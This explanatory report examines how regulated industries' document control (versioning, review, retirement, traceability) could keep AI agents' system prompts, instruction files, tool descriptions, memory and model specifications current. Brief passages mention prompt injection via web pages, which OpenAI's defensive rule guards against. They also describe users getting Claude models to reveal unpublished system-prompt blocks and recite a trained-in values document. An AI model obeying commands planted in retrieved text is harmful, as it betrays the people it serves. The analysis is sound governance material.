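# Document control for AI agents: keeping system prompts, policies and model specifications current

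## What document control is, and which documents direct AI agents

Document control is the system an organisation uses to approve, identify, issue, review, change and withdraw the documents that direct its work. Testing laboratories and drug manufacturers depend on it, often because regulations require it. A controlled document is one that staff may change only through this system, and only one version of it is in force at a time. The most familiar kind is the standard operating procedure (SOP), a written, approved set of steps for a recurring task such as preparing a fish sample for metal analysis.

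AI agents follow written instructions too. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses a sequence of actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, as well as answering questions. A behavioural specification is any text meant to determine how an agent acts, whether the agent reads it at run time or a developer trains the model to follow it. Like SOPs, these texts can become stale. An instruction is stale if it was correct when written but a later change, such as a company revising its refund terms or a supplier renaming a tool, has made it wrong. The practical question is how many of the methods that keep SOPs current could also keep instructions current for a fleet, meaning many agents, or many copies of one agent, that one organisation runs under shared instructions.

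### The life of one procedure

A laboratory division of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in Athens, Georgia, has a standard operating procedure (SOP) for document control, now in at least its fourth version. The SOP, *Document Control* (Smith, 2024), sets out the steps that every document in the division goes through, including the SOP itself. The EPA's agency-wide guidance on preparing SOPs (EPA, 2007) gives many of the reasons for these steps.

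The cycle begins when somebody sees the need for a document. The division's quality assurance coordinator, who runs the system, appoints an author and sends them a template that already has a document number. The author is typically a subject expert or the analyst who does the work, which helps keep the procedure from describing the work as a manager imagines it. The author stays responsible for the text until the coordinator reassigns it, which helps prevent documents that nobody feels entitled to correct. EPA wants the people who perform a task to write its SOP, in enough detail that someone with limited experience could reproduce the task unsupervised.

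The draft then goes to a technical reviewer. Reviewers have 30 days to comment on a revision, and they and the author go back and forth until every comment is resolved. An author who knows a job well tends to leave out habitual steps and cannot easily see that they are missing. EPA recommends that someone other than the writer try out the draft before it becomes final, which is a stronger check than reading it.

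Approval is separate from review. The coordinator checks the format, revision history and review form. Then the branch chief signs a branch's documents, or the deputy director signs those that bind the whole division. The manager who signs is accountable for the procedure, and an author and a friendly reviewer can't change how a laboratory works without that manager's approval.

An approved document gets a new revision number and an effective date. The SOP on document control, for example, is LSASDPROC-1000-R3, which gives the issuing division (LSASD), the document type (PROC), a serial number (1000) and the revision (R3, with R0 as the first issue). Without the revision number, two people could follow different versions of the same document and each believe they were complying. A chemist who doubts a measurement years later also needs to know which version of the method the analyst used,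 and EPA considers the revision number and date critical where results may serve as evidence.

The coordinator also keeps a master list of documents and their current revisions. EPA recommends that the list show each document's title, author, version, date of issue, status, responsible unit and any past versions. Without such a list, an organisation cannot tell which procedures it has or which are overdue for a check.

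The division issues an SOP by posting a password-protected file on its network and emailing the staff. Only that file is official, and each SOP carries the watermark "Uncontrolled When Printed". A printout above the bench may have been correct when somebody made it but can since have gone out of date. The system relies on individuals to catch this, since Smith leaves employees responsible for checking that any copies they hold are the latest.

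Posting a file does not change what people do, so they also have to be trained on it. Biotility's *Controlled Documents in the Workplace*, a teaching page from the University of Florida, includes training records among a regulated manufacturer's controlled documents. The quality assurance department is responsible for ensuring that they are up to date. Smith's procedure is most explicit about training when a change is urgent. The supervisor must then explain the revision to every affected employee and collect their dated initials.

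A document may go unchanged for years while the work it describes changes. To catch this, organisations use periodic review, a scheduled check that a document is still correct, whether or not anyone has asked for a change. EPA gives every one to two years as an example interval, while Smith sets four years for most SOPs, one year for drinking-water methods and five for forms and guidance. If the text is still correct, the author records that and the coordinator updates the review date. EPA also has reviewers consider whether the organisation still needs the SOP, a question that is easy to skip.

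A document that needs changing goes back through review, approval and numbering. This is change control, the rule that someone proposes a change, assesses its effects, obtains approval and records it before it takes effect. The SOP's first two revisions updated the names of divisions and branches and the title of the official who runs the system, because reorganisations had made the old ones wrong. When delay would put data quality in doubt, staff can amend a document immediately with a supervisor's dated initials, but the author must complete the full review form within 120 days, with no extensions.

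When the new version is posted, the coordinator has to take down the old one by marking it "ARCHIVED" in the text and the file name, moving it to a restricted folder and telling affected staff to stop using it. EPA gives archiving two competing aims, which are to prevent anyone from working from the old text and to let anyone examining past work find it.

Some written material does not need document control. The World Health Organization's training material for laboratories separates documents, such as standard operating procedures (SOPs), from records, such as completed forms, which hold permanent information and need no updating. Smith exempts equipment and software manuals that staff consult for general reference and do not have to follow. Text needs control if someone must act on it, which is much harder to determine for AI agents.

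### The texts that direct an agent

A language model produces only text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how software turns this text into action. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, context and a task. If the model's output includes a tool call, the software runs the tool and may include the result in the next prompt. Anything that directs the agent at run time must be in one of these prompts, and all other direction comes from training.

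| Text | Who writes it | When it can change | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | The model's developer | In practice, every few months | Through training |
| System prompt | The model's developer or the application's developer | At any time | At run time |
| Company policy | The deploying company | Whenever the company changes its rules | At run time, through a copy or a retrieved file |
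| Instruction file | The team that uses the agent, or its IT department | At any time | At run time, usually from the next session |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | Whenever the supplier updates the tool | At run time |
| Retrieved document | Anyone | At any time, often without notice | At run time, once the agent fetches it |
| Stored memory | The agent | During any session | At run time, in later sessions |

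A model specification is a document in which a developer states how it intends its models to behave. Examples include OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and the constitution Anthropic publishes for its model Claude. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a deployed model receives before any user message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one, but updates to it do not apply to the programming interface (API), where companies building their own products write their own prompts. System prompts can be short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the full 33-line prompt of Ark, a research coding agent. The prompt is longer than the program loop that drives the agent, and the software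 sends it to the model with every request.

Ark's prompt sits in one file, which anyone could number and archive like an SOP. Larger systems are harder to track. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OPENDEV, whose software assembles the system prompt at run time from separate sections, some of which load only under certain conditions or for a particular company's models. An archive of every section would not show which ones the model received on a given day. Outsiders know even less about what a model receives. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model gave detailed rules for the tool and said they came from extra blocks that follow the published core. A model's account of its own context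 is weak evidence alone, but Anthropic confirms that many chats use unpublished versions of the prompt.

A company that deploys an agent usually already has its policies, such as those on refunds or access to customer files, written down for employees. A policy reaches the agent when someone pastes or paraphrases it into a prompt, when the agent retrieves it, or when the company distributes it as an instruction file. For example, Anthropic lets organisations install a centrally managed instruction file for its coding agent, Claude Code, on every developer's machine. A paraphrase in a prompt does not change when the original policy is revised.

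Coding agents load instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. Teams generally store these files with their code. Claude Code combines the CLAUDE.md files in the working directory and every directory above it, and adds those from a subdirectory when the agent opens a file there. No file overrides another, and Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. Colleagues on the same project can also end up with different instructions. For example, if a project relies on AGENTS.md and a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md, Claude Code by default stops loading AGENTS.md in that developer's sessions. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs organisations that need a hard limit to permission settings, which the software enforces regardless of what the model does.

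Tool descriptions explain when a tool applies and how to call it, and a model given a wrong description will tend to call the tool wrongly. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services, the description comes from the server that offers the tool, so an outside supplier writes part of the agent's instructions. Servers that support change notices should, under the protocol, send one to subscribed clients when their list of tools changes. Smith handles the equivalent problem on paper by having the coordinator list external documents by title, number and edition, and review the list once a year. A yearly review would be slow for tool descriptions, which a supplier can rewrite overnight.

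Retrieved documents are those the agent fetches while it works, such as web pages, manuals and internal wikis. OpenAI gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, so an agent should not obey a command hidden in a web page. But a higher-ranking instruction can delegate authority to them. If a user asks an agent to follow the deployment guide, the agent will treat the guide as an SOP, even if it is five years old. Smith's exemption for manuals is therefore hard to apply to agents, because the same page can be reference material in one task and binding procedure in the next.

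Stored memory is the least controlled of the documents that direct agents. An agent that works across many sessions must retain and reuse information, as *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) explains, and it often writes the notes itself. Claude Code records the user's corrections and preferences, and according to Anthropic it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes into every session. LLMA-Mem, the memory system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), also stores procedures and inserts the relevant ones into an agent's prompt. The template for each entry has fields for a title, a success rate and a strategy, but none for a date, a version or an approver.

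When several of these texts reach a model together and conflict, their rank has to determine which one it follows. OpenAI ranks the fixed rules of the Model Spec first, followed by its own system messages, the application developer's messages, the user's messages and, last, guidelines that context alone can override. If two instructions of equal rank conflict, the model follows the later one. Document control removes a withdrawn standard operating procedure from the workplace, but a superseded instruction can stay in the conversation, and the model has to work out each time that it no longer applies.

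### Run-time text and training targets

An edit to run-time text takes effect at once, or at the latest when the agent next loads the file. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) contrasts this with retraining and cites Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted a line from Grok's prompt that encouraged well-substantiated but "politically incorrect" claims. It added a similar line on 12 July and edited the prompt again on 15 July. The model itself need not change. Willison notes, for example, that Anthropic updated the prompt of its Haiku 4.5 model three months after the original. Operators can therefore correct an outdated line across all their agents quickly, but a bad edit spreads just as fast.

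Editing a model specification does not change any deployed model. The developer must first turn the text into training material, train a model on it and release the result. Anthropic uses Claude to produce some of this material from Claude's constitution, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant and rankings of possible responses. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training may lag behind the text, which it usually writes zero to three months ahead of current behaviour. Even without a delay, behaviour can differ from the specification because training can inadvertently teach contradictory behaviour, cannot cover every situation, and may generalise in unintended ways. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) reported compliance of 72% to 89% for six OpenAI models. Their automated grader's instructions include the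 Model Spec, so revising the text can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

Trained-in text is also hard to withdraw. Deleting a line from a system prompt takes effect at the next request, but deleting one from a specification does not change existing models. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt, and Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the full text at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the length of that model's published prompt.

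To describe what directs its agents, an organisation needs to record the model as well as its own files, because the model's training reflects some earlier version of the developer's specification. A baseline is a recorded combination of model, prompt, tools and policies that the organisation tested and approved together. When any part of the baseline changes, a regression test repeats the earlier tests to check whether anything that worked has stopped working.

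### Four tasks and the evidence on them

Keeping agents' instructions current involves four tasks: versioning, review, retirement and traceability. Versioning identifies each text and establishes which one is in force, which is difficult when software builds the prompt from parts. Review should catch outdated instructions before an agent acts on them, and someone needs to be responsible for it, even for tool descriptions and memory notes. Retirement means withdrawing an instruction and removing every copy an agent could still act on, including paraphrases in other people's prompts. Traceability means being able to link an action to the version of the instruction in force at the time, and that instruction to its reason and approver.

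The different kinds of evidence on these tasks are easiest to weigh separately, because each supports a different sort of conclusion. A regulation shows what an authority requires, but not whether anyone complies. An accident report can link an outdated page to a particular disaster without showing how often such pages cause harm. Experiments on agents can isolate a cause, though their conditions may be quite different from those of ordinary work.

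## What the regulations require of controlled procedures

The rules on controlled procedures come from several authorities and do not all bind companies to the same degree. US federal rules are law and appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), where "10 CFR 50" means part 50 of title 10. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets quality criteria for nuclear plants in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug manufacturing in 21 CFR 211, and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airline manuals in 14 CFR 121. Plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals come under 29 CFR 1910.119, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992 as *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*.

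Drug manufacturers in the EU follow a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Its chapter on documentation is the European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011). The Commission's index to the guide, *EudraLex Volume 4*, presents it as guidance for interpreting the principles in EU directives. Chapter 4 therefore uses "should" in its instructions to manufacturers, while the US rules use "shall".

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them binding. ISO 9001 covers quality management in any line of work, and over one million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026* from ANSI, the American standards body. ISO 13485 is the equivalent for medical devices. The FDA rewrote its device quality rule, 21 CFR 820, to incorporate ISO 13485, so clause 4.2 of that standard, on documents and records, has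 been law since 2 February 2026 for companies that make devices for the US market.

None of these texts mentions prompts, but some define instructions broadly enough to include them. In EU Chapter 4, "written" covers anything recorded on a medium that can produce human-readable data, and the same requirements apply to every medium. A system prompt in a text file would meet that definition. Criterion V of Appendix B requires companies to have documented instructions "of a type appropriate to the circumstances" for work affecting quality, and to follow them.

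The texts compare as follows on versioning, review, retirement and traceability.

| Rule | Versioning | Review | Retirement | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants: 10 CFR 50, Appendix B | Control over the issue of documents and every change | Before release and at each change | Approved documents in use where the work happens | Quality records, for a period the plant sets within other rules |
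| US medicines: 21 CFR 211 | Approval of every procedure and change | Yearly evaluation of product data to see whether procedures need changing | No clause on old procedures | Batch record reproduces the master instructions |
| EU medicines: GMP Chapter 4 | Unique identity, effective date, inventory of documents | "Regularly", with no interval | No clause on old copies, but a check of the workstation before each run | Batch record based on the currently approved instructions |
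| Medical devices: ISO 13485, clause 4.2 | Current revision status shown | As necessary, with fresh approval | Obsolete documents marked and kept from unintended use | A copy of each obsolete document kept for at least the device's lifetime |
| Chemical plants: 29 CFR 1910.119 | No rule on numbering | As often as necessary, plus yearly certification | No clause on old copies | No duty to keep superseded operating procedures |
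| Airlines: 14 CFR 121.135 and 121.137 | Date of last revision on each page | Manual kept current, with no interval | Each holder updates their own copy | No clause on old versions |
| Any organisation: ISO 9001:2015, clause 7.5 | Identification, such as a title, date or number, and control of changes | When a document is created or updated | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation |

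### Who may approve a procedure

The FDA is the most specific about approval. Under 21 CFR 211.100, the units that do the work draft, review and approve their production procedures, and then a quality control unit reviews and approves them again. Every later change, however small, needs the same approvals. Section 211.22 gives the quality control unit the authority to reject any procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The production department, which has output targets to meet, therefore can't relax a step on its own.

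Nuclear plants can choose approvers more freely, but are more restricted in changing them. Criterion VI of Appendix B requires authorised personnel to review documents for adequacy and approve them for release, and the NRC applies nearly the same wording to the transport of radioactive material in 10 CFR 71.113. The organisations that reviewed and approved the original must also review and approve changes, unless the company designates another. ISO 13485 has a similar clause, but also requires a substitute approver to have access to the background information behind the original decision, which is useful because someone who does not know why a step exists may well approve its removal.

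The other texts leave more to the company. EU Chapter 4 calls for "appropriate and authorised persons" to approve, sign and date instructions. OSHA requires an employer's procedure for managing changes to cover authorisation, but does not specify who gives it. ISO 9001 requires review and approval for suitability and adequacy, which an organisation could satisfy by letting the author's own manager sign.

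Regulators also review the system of approval itself. The introduction to Appendix B requires anyone who applies to build a nuclear plant to describe the plant's quality assurance programme in a preliminary safety analysis report. The NRC can therefore object to how a company plans to control its procedures before the company has written most of them. Similarly, an organisation with many agents could centrally approve the process for changing prompts and leave individual edits to its teams. If it followed the FDA's approach, it would also require someone outside the team that wrote a prompt to approve each edit.

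### Calendar review and triggered review

A procedure can come up for review because a date has arrived or because something has changed. The EPA laboratory in Athens, Georgia, relies heavily on dates, usually at four-year intervals, which it chose itself. None of the rules in the table sets a deadline for rereading a procedure, although two come close.

OSHA's rule for chemical plants, 1910.119(f), requires employers to review operating procedures as often as necessary to make sure that they reflect current operating practice, including changes in chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities. Employers must also certify every year, whether or not anything has changed, that the procedures are current and accurate.

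In 1993 Joanne Linhard of Organization Resources Counselors, a consultancy, asked OSHA whether the yearly certificate required a yearly review. OSHA (1994) replied that it did not, provided the employer had started with accurate, reviewed procedures and had an effective system for managing changes. Under those conditions the reasoning is sound, because procedures that were right at the start and have been updated after every relevant change must still be right, and rereading them would add nothing.

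The certificate then depends on the same change process it might have checked. If a modification never went through that process, nothing prompts anyone to look at the procedure, and the manager who signs months later has no more reason to notice than anyone had at the time. Practice can also drift without a modification, for instance when operators find a quicker order of steps and teach it to new colleagues. Investigators of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which came under this rule, found outdated start-up procedures there. A yearly signature is of little use for catching unreported changes unless somebody compares the procedure with the work.

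The EPA, which regulates accidental chemical releases, has used both designs. For its most heavily regulated tier of processes, 40 CFR 68.69 repeats OSHA's requirements to review procedures as often as necessary and certify them every year. For a less demanding tier, 40 CFR 68.52 requires the owner to update procedures "whenever a major change occurs", before starting up the changed process, and its paragraph on updating doesn't require yearly certification. The EPA evidently saw updates for major changes as the minimum and yearly certification as an extra safeguard for more hazardous plants.

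The FDA, by contrast, requires a yearly review based on results. Under 21 CFR 211.180(e), a manufacturer must keep records it can use to evaluate each drug's quality standards at least once a year and decide whether specifications or procedures need to change. The evaluation covers a representative number of batches, approved or rejected, along with complaints, recalls, returned products and investigations. A year of rejected batches can reveal a step that works badly but looks sensible on paper, which a reviewer might miss when rereading the procedure.

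Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes an AI case of this kind in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company used an AI tool to propose a risk rating for each deviation from procedure in its factories. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked plausible. During a periodic review, the team compared a few months of ratings and found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model gave events low scores when familiar words such as "sterile" were missing. The company then required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on. This is one consultant's account of one client, but it illustrates why approving outputs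 one at a time does not replace reviewing them together.

Scheduled reviews can also catch the combined effect of many small changes. Twenty edits to a prompt could each pass review and together leave it contradicting itself, because a review triggered by one edit tends to look only at that edit. The 2011 EU rules on computerised systems in drug manufacturing, known as Annex 11, already require periodic evaluation. A 2025 draft would extend that evaluation to document changes and the combined impact of changes, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*.

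### Management of change

OSHA uses the term "management of change" for the system that makes a change to a plant trigger a change to its procedures. Suppose operators follow a procedure for filling a tank by running a pump for ten minutes, and the company wants to install a faster pump. The procedure would be wrong as soon as the new pump starts, even though nobody has edited it.

Paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119 deals with this before the pump goes in. The employer must have a written procedure for handling changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, that procedure must address five matters:

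- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time needed for the change
- who has to authorise it

The engineer who wants the pump must therefore deal with the question about operating procedures while the pump is still a proposal. The employer must then inform and train the affected operators, maintenance staff and contractors before the process starts up again. If the change alters an operating procedure, the employer must update the text. For larger modifications, paragraph (i) adds a safety review before start-up to confirm, among other things, that adequate procedures are in place. Start-up is a good time for the check because the old instruction does no harm while the pump is idle.

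A change needs no review if it is a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump of the same rating. Without this exemption, a plant would have to review every replacement of a worn-out gasket.

In its guidance on the rule, OSHA gives special attention to temporary changes, which have caused a number of catastrophes. It advises employers to set a time limit on each one and monitor it, because temporary changes otherwise tend to become permanent. Under the same guidance, a checklist and an authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from several departments.

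Much of this would transfer to agents. A company could be required to list the prompts that quote its refund terms before revised terms take effect. A line added to a prompt during an outage, telling agents to skip a failing service, could carry an expiry date. The difficulty is knowing which instructions depend on what. A chemical plant's engineers usually know which procedure mentions a pump, but a refund rule may remain as a paraphrase in prompts that nobody has listed.

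The exemption for replacements in kind is less safe to copy. A new model behind an unchanged programming interface looks like a replacement in kind because every call still works, but it has no equivalent of a pump's rating that would let a buyer check how it reads a particular prompt. Guo and Wolfe's tests showed that even OpenAI's own models fall short of its published specification. A fleet operator would do better to review every change of model.

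OSHA's rule addresses an employer who decides when to alter the plant, but someone running agents may learn only afterwards that an outside supplier has rewritten a tool description or withdrawn a model. Triggered review then requires a way to detect these changes, such as an automatic comparison of today's tool descriptions with yesterday's. Where nobody can build one, a scheduled check is the only remaining protection.

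### Obsolete copies and old versions

ISO 13485 has the clearest requirements for obsolete documents. A device manufacturer must prevent their unintended use and suitably identify any it keeps. The FDA's earlier device rule, which the standard replaced, more bluntly required companies to remove obsolete documents promptly from every point of use or otherwise prevent their unintended use.

Criterion VI of Appendix B requires plants to distribute approved documents, including changes, to the place where the work is done, and to make sure that people use them there. A worker who has the current drawing has little reason to consult an old one. However, the criterion does not separately require plants to remove old copies, so some may remain in the work area.

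Under 14 CFR 121.137, an airline supplies its manual and any changes to crew, ground staff, maintenance staff and the FAA's representatives, and each holder must keep their own copy up to date. Section 121.135 requires the manual to be easy to revise and to have a revision date on each page, so anyone can compare two versions of a page and see which is newer. A fleet of AI agents doesn't need to rely on each agent to update its own copy, because every agent can load the same central file at the start of a task. However, changes to that file don't reach copies in the agents' stored memory.

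An older wording of Chapter 4 of Europe's medicines rules, which survives in the Translation Centre's *GMP Rules Chapter 4*, called for systems "to prevent inadvertent use of superseded documents" after a revision. The 2011 text drops that sentence but keeps the duty to review documents regularly. A revision drafted in 2025, *Chapter 4* from PIC/S (a cooperation scheme among medicines inspectorates), would bring back control over "issuance, revision, superseding and withdrawal" and require revision histories. The FDA's drug rule has a similar gap. It requires manufacturers to destroy obsolete labels but has no matching clause for obsolete procedures.

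The 2011 text has one practical safeguard in its requirements for processing and packaging instructions. Before starting, staff must check that the equipment and workstation are clear of previous products, and of materials and documents the job does not need. On a packaging line, this is called line clearance. Staff remove whatever does not belong, including old pages the document office doesn't know about. The equivalent for an agent would be to start each task with a fresh context and load only the approved texts. This would clear out old conversation and stray notes, which no document register would list, but the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned.

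Organizations must keep old versions as well as withdraw them from use, and the rules set very different retention periods. Under ISO 13485, a manufacturer must keep at least one copy of each obsolete document that governed how it made or tested a device, for at least the device's lifetime. If a pacemaker model has a ten-year lifetime, the manufacturer must keep the assembly instructions for at least ten years, even if it replaced them a month after using them.

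Drug rules focus on the batch. In the United States, 21 CFR 211.180 requires manufacturers to keep batch records for at least one year after the batch expires. Section 211.188 requires each batch record to include an accurate reproduction of the master production instructions, so an investigator can see which version was in force alongside the results it produced. EU manufacturers must keep batch documentation for one year after expiry or five years after a Qualified Person (the named expert who certifies batches for sale) certifies the batch, whichever is longer. If a batch is certified in January 2026 and expires in December 2027, the manufacturer must keep its documentation until January 2031, five years after certification.

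Both approaches set the retention period by the life of the product, not by the date the instruction was replaced. If an agent helped decide on a 25-year mortgage, the same principle would require keeping its prompt for 25 years. The American drug rule also suggests a simple way to do this, which is to store the record of what the model did together with the full text it received. For systems that assemble prompts from parts at run time, as OPENDEV does, this is more dependable than reconstructing the prompt from archived sections.

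OSHA's rule does not require employers to keep superseded operating procedures, and the two airline sections do not require airlines to keep old manual pages. These rules are mainly meant to govern current work. After an accident, though, an investigator may want last year's version as much as the current one.

### The position in December 2026

ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, according to Behaviour's *Training in 2027*. It replaces the 2015 edition, but certified organisations have a transition period, so many will continue to work from the old text for now. The changes to document control look modest. In January, while the text was still in draft, Omnex's *What's Changing in ISO 9001:2026* (2026) reported that organisations would need to have records "available as evidence" rather than "retain" them. Omnex, a consultancy, attributes the rewording partly to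 translation, since some languages do not clearly separate maintaining a document from retaining a record. The certification body DNV, in *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage*, also expected stronger requirements for managing changes to the quality system.

The EU's medicines rules are less settled. The Commission consulted from July to October 2025 on revisions to Chapter 4 and Annex 11, and on a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from a conference that reviewers had finished with the comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22 by April 2026 but were still working through about 2,900 on Annex 11. The European Medicines Agency plans to give the Commission final texts of all three in the last quarter of 2026, according to *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The texts were still in progress on 25 November,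 according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*. The 2011 versions of Chapter 4 and Annex 11 therefore remain in force.

The existing *Annex 11* (2011) may already apply to some prompts. It requires manufacturers to change computerised systems, including their configurations, only in a controlled manner and under a defined procedure. A system prompt is a setting that changes what the software does, so an inspector could reasonably treat it as part of the configuration. Under the annex, manufacturers should also record why they change or delete data that matter to product quality.

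The draft Chapter 4 would add to traceability by requiring records to identify the individual or system that performed a task, and when. Records should also show what somebody decided and why, including what influenced the decision at the time. For an agent, those influences would seem to include the instructions in its context. The manufacturer would remain accountable for documents it produces with AI.

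PIC/S's *Annex 22*, also a draft, goes furthest on change control. Before a company puts a tested model into operation, it should place the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. It should then document any change to these, including a change to the physical objects the model inspects, and assess whether the model needs retesting. A decision not to retest needs full justification. The draft also calls for measures to detect unauthorised changes and for regular checks that incoming data still resemble the data used in testing. OSHA's management of change is similar, but it leads to revised written procedures rather than a new test. A fleet of agents needs both, because a new model can make the existing prompt unsuitable, and changing the prompt can invalidate earlier test results.

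However, most AI agents would fall outside these clauses. The draft covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs and do not learn during use. It excludes large language models and advises against using them in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For less critical work, the draft says qualified staff should be responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable, and companies "may" consider the annex's other principles where they apply.

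That exclusion may not last. Paris reports that many commenters opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and favoured rules based on how critical the use is and what controls surround it. The agency held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and a report of recommendations was expected from it, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22 EMA Workshop on AI in GMP*. If the final annex allows language models under such conditions, its change-control clauses could become the first in this group of rules to apply directly to an agent's instructions.

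### From requirement to practice

Nearly all the rules require somebody with authority to approve an instruction before anyone uses it, and most require the current version to reach the people who do the work. These similarities come partly from borrowing. The EPA's rule repeats OSHA's almost word for word, the NRC reused its own clause for transport, and ISO 13485 was based on an earlier edition of ISO 9001. The agreement among the rules is good evidence of what authorities have long considered sensible, but weaker evidence that the practices prevent harm.

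The differences between the regulations are even harder to interpret. Chemical plants certify their procedures yearly and airlines do not, but the industries also differ in their hazards, staff and inspectors, so comparing their accident records would not show which design is better. Companies also do not always comply. Appendix B dates from 1970, and the NRC still keeps a list of inspection reports in which it found violations of Criterion VI or failures to conform to it. The list includes a Toronto supplier of safety-related components in 2015 and a steel fabricator in Georgia in 2013. It does not show how many inspections found nothing wrong, so it cannot give a failure rate.

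## How often controlled documents are ignored or out of date

Inspection records mainly show whether a company has a procedure and whether its staff follow it, while research on medical guidelines shows how soon a text that was right when published becomes wrong. None of these figures covers AI agents, but they come from fields where people have practised document control for decades, and they give a rough idea of how often a text needs checking.

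### Procedures that inspectors found missing or ignored

FDA investigators list conditions that may break the rules on a Form 483, and each year the agency publishes spreadsheets of the regulations cited on these forms. *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, a tally of the drug and device figures by the trade site GMP Insiders, lists 2,837 citations for drug manufacturing in the year to September 2025, spread over 316 provisions. The most cited provision, 21 CFR 211.22(d), requires the quality control unit to have written procedures and follow them. Investigators cited it 243 times, or 8.6% of the total.

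Three other entries in the drug top ten concern procedures. Investigators cited companies 162 times for lacking adequate written production procedures, 70 times over cleaning procedures and 68 times over procedures to keep sterile products free of contamination. Together with the 243, these make 543 citations, or 19% of the total.

The ranking has been stable for a long time. *Improving U.S. Drug and Medical Product Quality*, an article by Miller, an FDA official, ranks "procedures not in writing or fully followed" first among drug observations over ten years, at both American and foreign plants, but gives no counts. RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* reports another official's figure of 184 citations of 211.22(d) for the year to September 2024. The rise to 243 is about a third, but more inspections would produce more citations even if companies'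 behavior hadn't changed.

These numbers cannot show what share of drug plants ignore their procedures, because one badly run plant can receive many citations. The sample also overrepresents sites likely to have problems, because the law requires the FDA to schedule inspections by risk, taking account of a site's recalls and inspection history. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 3,732 routine and for-cause inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, when 13,711 drug establishments and 29,178 device establishments were registered. Investigators made 355 of those inspections because of a complaint or another reason to suspect a problem. The spreadsheets also omit forms that investigators prepare by hand, because they draw only on those produced with the agency's electronic tools, according to FDA's *Inspection Observations*.

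Another difficulty is that a company gets the same 211.22(d) citation whether it has no written procedure or its staff ignore a good one. The citation also doesn't show whether the procedure was out of date, which could be why staff stopped following it.

Document control is not among the ten most-cited device provisions in GMP Insiders' figures, which cover 2,660 citations, although the device rule then in force had a section on it. The tenth entry, on training procedures, has 50 citations, so no single document-control provision can have had more than 50, though several together might. The pattern may continue under the new device rule. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists risk management, purchasing and complaint handling among the most frequent observations so far.

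Private auditors report a very different picture. *What Our Auditors Are Finding Lately* summarises 33 audits that The FDA Group carried out in five countries between August and November 2025. The FDA Group is a consultancy and has no part in the FDA's inspections. Documentation and change control was the most common category of finding and came up in 70% of the audits. But the auditors rated none of their findings critical and only about 15% major.

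The two sets of figures are compatible. An FDA investigator writes an observation when a product may be in violation, while a hired auditor also notes smaller lapses, such as a missing signature or a procedure that is a month overdue. Such lapses in document control are probably common but seldom serious enough by themselves for a regulator to cite. Thirty-three audits from one firm's customers are too few to establish how common they are.

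### A drug maker whose procedures came from AI

Approving a document does little good if the approver has not checked it. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter of 2 April about a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm told investigators that, to comply with FDA requirements, it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The agency found that the firm had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, and cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents.

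Investigators also told the firm that it should have validated its manufacturing process before distributing the drugs. The firm replied that it had not known about this requirement because it had never appeared in the AI agent's output. If production resumes, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and approve anything an AI agent contributes to this work.

Investigators also saw insects and filth at the plant, and the firm had released drugs without testing them for microbes, so the letter is poor evidence of how much harm the AI-written procedures did. It does show that the FDA applies its existing approval rule to a procedure whether a person or an AI drafted it. Periodic review would have been the wrong safeguard here, since documents that nobody checked may have been wrong from the start.

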